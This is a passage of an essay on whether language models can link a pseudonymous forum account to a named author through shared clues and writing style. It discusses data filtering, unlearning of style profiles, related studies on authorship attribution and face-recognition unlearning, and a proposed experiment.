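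In another task, the data had no label like "City 50337" for the models to attach their inferences to. The models were given only numbers produced by two unnamed functions, and had to pick out those two functions from a list of five. They did poorly, but better than the baseline. The data were more like unsigned posts than like oxbow_ledger's, and the result suggests that a pseudonym makes the inference easier by giving the clues a common label.

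GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. The researchers doubted that the models of 2024 could make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They pointed out that ordinary training data, unlike their special datasets, contains many irrelevant documents, but they thought its variety might help models make inferences. Both points apply to Tollvane, whose few clues would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

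*Out-of-Context Abduction* comes closer to linking a writing style with a name. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then put sample replies into a conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. Replies in German made GPT-4o more likely to answer "Pangolin." GPT-4o had little success with the other two, and replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl." The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

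If a trade magazine once described Tollvane as the hydrologist who calls floods "loans falling due," a model might use that description to recognise her posts. But answering in German is a much more obvious habit, and the model succeeded with only one chatbot in three. It also had the replies in its prompt, so it did not have to combine everything during training.

Models can also infer a trait that no training document names. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions work in which models trained only to make risky choices described themselves as risky when asked. None of these experiments gave a model two names for one person, but together they make it plausible that a model could learn to link two such names from clues alone.

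### Filtering the training data

Removing every document that states the link before training the next model may not prevent that model from learning it. In Tollvane's case, there might be only one such document, a moderator's post, or none at all. The new model could still learn the link from the remaining posts and articles, or learn the clues and supply them when a user asks the right question.

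Filtering would work better if it removed clues as well. The developer could cut the gauge from the forum posts and leave everything else in place, which is easier and more precise to do before training than after. How much this helps depends on what else the two sets of texts share. If they also share the eleven common clues, cutting the gauge still leaves only 0.6 other people who match. The developer would have to cut three more clues to raise that to about 15.

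Somebody also has to find the clues. Tollvane could list the ones she remembers, but people are poor judges of what gives them away, and she may not have noticed that she mentioned the same conference in both her posts and her articles. A developer could have a model compare the two and report every unusual detail they share, which is the same comparison someone would run to unmask her. This is feasible for one person who asks, but doing it in advance for every pseudonym on a forum would require identifying all the users first.

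The result would also go out of date. Tollvane is still posting, and after the next flood she may mention something new in both places. A developer who filters the data for one model has to look for clues again before training the next model, which may be better at using clues that the filter missed.

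## Removing the link between a writing style and its author

Even if the developer filters out the gauge and every other fact that the articles and the posts share, a model could still link Ruth Tollvane to oxbow_ledger by her style alone. In both the articles and the posts, she starts objections with "Granted," and gives measurements with a margin of error.

A model might use any of three abilities to identify an author from their writing. It can detect features of style, such as a writer's habit of giving margins of error. Its weights may associate a way of writing with a particular author's name. It can also compare two texts in its prompt and judge whether one person wrote both, even if it has learned nothing about that person.

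If unlearning can help Tollvane here, it has to work on the profile, because only the profile is specific to her. A model that could no longer recognize margins of error, or the tone of "Granted," would be worse at reading and editing everyone's writing. Comparing texts relies on that same recognition and on general reasoning, so that ability contains nothing about Tollvane to remove.

Losing the model's profile of her writing would also matter less to her than losing facts about her, because her articles carry her byline and hardly anyone needs a model to recognise them without it. She could write to the developer under her own name, ask that the model stop recognising her writing, and attach her articles without mentioning the forum. The forget set would contain the articles without bylines, each followed by "Who wrote this?", and the retain set would contain the 25 facts about her, so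 nobody would have to write down her secret.

The model may, however, have a second profile under the name oxbow_ledger. A colleague could paste in one of her signed articles and ask which forum user writes like this. To prevent this, she would have to send another request from her forum account. Neither request would mention the other name, but a developer who compared both sets of texts might notice the resemblance.

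### Style in a model's activations

Models seem to learn to represent style without any training in authorship attribution. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied encoders, which turn a passage into lists of numbers instead of continuing it. It compared three versions of one small encoder, all trained to match passages from different papers by the same authors. Probes on the activations predicted features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the." At the best layer, the probes accounted for about 58% of the variation in average word length for all three versions and for another encoder with no attribution training.

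The three versions differed much more in how well they used these features. One averaged each passage's activations before comparing passages and found 12% of the right passages in its top 20 results. Another compared passages token by token and found 49%. The encoder without attribution training found 17%.

To find where the encoders used this information, Kulumba and colleagues copied activations from a passage by the right authors into the encoders as they processed a passage by the wrong ones. In the averaging version, copying layer 10 was enough to restore the right ranking in over 75% of cases. The token-by-token version needed layer 16. The encoders were small, the features were generic, and no test involved a named author, so the results concern how encoders detect and compare styles, rather than profiles of particular authors.

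They also suggest that probes would be a poor test of whether a developer had removed Tollvane's profile. A researcher could train a probe to separate her articles from those of other hydrologists, and it would probably succeed even on a model that had not been trained on her writing. The probe would get the stylistic features from the model and learn from its own training examples which combination is hers.

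A model can also represent a property of a text and fail to use it in an answer. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock tested whether models can tell German texts written by people from those written by AI, which is a different task from identifying a particular author. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Further training with 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved the answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. If the same is true of identifying named authors, training a model to answer "I don't know" to "Who wrote this?" might change only its answers, and possibly only for one kind of text.

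### Style and subject matter

A profile of Tollvane would mix how she writes with what she writes about. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, separate the two in a formula. If c is some content, the probability that author a produces a text t is

P(t | a) = Σ P(c | a) · P(t | a, c), summed over all possible contents c.

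The first factor is the author's subject, such as flood warnings, and the second is their style, such as calling floods "loans falling due."

To make a model rely more on style, Wang and colleagues have another model rewrite each training passage as plain statements with the same content. They train a temporary adapter on these statements and find the directions in the activations to which it responds most strongly. If the columns of V are those directions, the method replaces the activations x in selected parts of the model with

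x − VVᵀx,

and trains the final adapter on what is left. This improved accuracy by up to 29% over the best earlier method on three sets of texts, although the researchers expect style and content to be only partly separable.

Projecting out style instead would weaken the model's ability to detect everyone's style in order to hide one person's, because the projection applies to every text the model processes. The plain rewrites are more useful for Tollvane. If a model still names her when given a rewritten article, it is identifying her by her subject matter, and removing her style would not be enough.

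### Unlearning and imitation

No published experiment appears to have tried to make a language model stop recognising one author's writing. The closest is a study of imitation, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026). It tested whether unlearning removes an author's style as well as copied passages, because European copyright law can protect more than exact wording. Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch or English. Each passage was paired with a prompt that asked for a scene like it in the style of the author or work. They then applied the unlearning method NPO to about 130 of the passages, including all those by some authors and those from single books by others.

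GPT-5-nano rated how similar each new answer was to the original passage, from 0 to 1. For the passages to be forgotten, the scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.25–0.35. Some answers remained very similar or nearly identical to the originals on individual measures, especially characters and invented worlds.

Part of this fall may have little to do with style. Before unlearning, the model recited almost every passage word for word, and a recited passage has the same style as the original. Afterwards, it recited none of the passages it was supposed to forget, so the scores would have dropped sharply even if it had kept a good general idea of how each author writes. Any such idea would have been indirect, because an AI had translated every passage.

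The remaining similarity is also hard to interpret. Before any fine-tuning, the model averaged 0.18 on the two style measures in English and 0.08 in Dutch, so some of what it learned seems to have survived NPO. But the original model answered prompts about general scenarios, while the unlearned model answered the training questions. Those questions mention particular characters and settings, which could alone have made the answers more similar.

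NPO also affected passages that the model was supposed to keep. In English, the model's writing-style score for these passages fell from 0.99 to 0.82, and the share it recited exactly fell from 100% to 55%. Losing the ability to recite old novels may not do much harm in itself.

### From imitation to recognition

Tollvane is mainly worried about recognition, in which a model identifies an author from their writing style. Imitation is the reverse task of producing a style from a name. To test how the two are related, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and community of each of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in that account's style. They then showed Opus 5.5 each imitation and asked who had written it. The table groups the accounts by whether Opus 5.5 had rated the name as familiar and whether it had identified the account from real comments.

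| Name familiar | Identified from real comments | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

The pattern fits the idea that one stored profile supports both abilities. Familiarity with a name was not enough (4% in the second row). The model apparently also needed to have learned how the person writes or what they write about, since an imitation can reveal its target by mentioning a favourite subject.

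Another possible explanation is that Opus 5.5 tends to guess certain usernames in each community, whether a comment is real or an imitation. A researcher could check this by counting how often it gives the same usernames for imitations of other people in that community.

A model can also recognise a writing style that it can't imitate well. For 92 of the 166 accounts in the first row, Opus 5.5 had identified the person from real comments but named them from neither imitation. Recognising a style may be easier than reproducing it. An unlearning method that stopped a model from imitating Tollvane could therefore leave it able to recognise her posts, and the results of Scharrenberg and Sun can't rule that out. The reversal curse is another reason for caution, because training that weakens the link from her name to her style might not weaken the link from her style to her name.

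### Forgetting a face

Research on face recognition has dealt with a similar problem more directly. A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, trained such a model on 100,000 people and tested it on people it had never seen. At a similarity threshold where it wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, it correctly matched 91% of pairs showing the same person. Deleting someone's photographs and retraining would therefore not stop the model from recognising them.

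Similarly, a language model retrained without any of Tollvane's writing might still match one of her posts to one of her articles if a user pasted in both.

Öztürk and colleagues instead trained their model to fail on 1,000 chosen people. One of their methods gives each photograph x of such a person its own target direction U, nearly at right angles to all the others, and minimises

1 − ⟨f(x), U⟩, averaged over the photographs,

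where f(x) is the model's list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how closely two directions agree. Two photographs of one person then end up as far apart as photographs of strangers. An older method, hard dispersion, pushes apart the most similar photographs of each person. The table gives the results at the strict threshold. The last column measures how often the model could find a person it was supposed to keep in a database of more than 50,000.

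| Method | Pairs matched: photographs used in forgetting | Pairs matched: new photographs | Other people found in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Hard dispersion | 10% | 13% | 93% |
| Separate targets | 0% | 11% | 69% |

Forgetting worked less well on new photographs. With a looser threshold that allows one false match in 100, the separate-target method still left 38% of these pairs matched. Averaging several photographs of the same person into one record also made people easier to recognise again. At an intermediate threshold, it raised the share of matches after the separate-target method from 1% to 27%. Tollvane's new posts would be like the new photographs, and a user pasting in twenty of her articles instead of one would resemble the averaging.

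Training a model to fail only on Tollvane's texts might create the very profile she wants to remove, because the model has to detect that a text is hers to treat it differently. The weights would then depend on how she writes, so by Deeb and Roger's definition nothing would have been erased. Someone could also notice that the model matches other people's texts well and fails only on hers.

It is therefore better to keep a model's ability to compare texts. Writers can make their texts harder to match by editing them or having software rewrite them, as the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes. *UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, 2022) altered texts before publication so that attribution models trained on them would learn misleading features. This cut the models' accuracy to about 35% while largely preserving the texts' meaning. Both approaches change only the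 text, so they don't affect a profile that a trained model already has.

### An experiment on one author's profile

A direct test would need authors whose writing a model recognises and a way to tell whether the model has lost what it learned about an author's style or has become worse in general. A researcher could recruit 100 people who each write signed articles and separate posts under a pseudonym. The researcher would train a model on the articles, with their bylines, but not on the posts, so the model could connect the posts to their authors only through what it had learned from the articles.

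The researcher would then try to remove some of the profiles, using only the articles, and compare the result with two control models. The first would be trained without the chosen authors' articles. The second would be trained on the plain rewrites of those articles, still with the bylines, so it would learn what each author writes about but have little chance to learn how they write. This second control is close to what Tollvane wants. It also makes clear what the retraining standard means for style, because the developer no longer has to decide which documents the model should never have read.

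| Test | Result if unlearning removed only the style profile |
|---|---|
| Name the author of an unsigned post | No more accurate than the plain-rewrite control |
| Choose the author of a post from a list of 20 names | No more accurate than the plain-rewrite control |
| Write a passage in the author's style | No closer to the author than the control's attempt |
| Decide which of two unsigned texts has the same author as a third | As accurate as before |
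| Describe the style of an unsigned text | As accurate as before |
| Answer questions about the author's life and subjects | As accurate as before |
| Name other authors on the same subject | As accurate as before |

Each author should also write a few posts on an assigned subject. If the model no longer identifies a hydrologist from her posts about floods but still identifies her from her posts about cooking, the method has removed her link to the subject but not to her style. The researcher should repeat the questions at high reasoning effort, which helps models identify authors they have learned little about. A different model should judge the imitations.

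To allow for general damage, the researcher would subtract the loss for authors whose profiles the model was supposed to keep:

selective loss = (before − after for the target) − (before − after for the others).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% for the targets and from 80% to 70% for the others, the selective loss is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Accuracy on the targets' posts should then stay low when the researcher retrains the model on some of the other deleted profiles.

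Finding a suitable model may be the hardest part. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the main comparison by Desai and colleagues, rarely named the right writer. Most outside researchers would therefore have to teach a model the 100 styles by fine-tuning, and profiles learned that way would probably be easier to remove than Tollvane's. Anthropic or Google could run the test on a model that already recognises many people, with authors who agree to take part.
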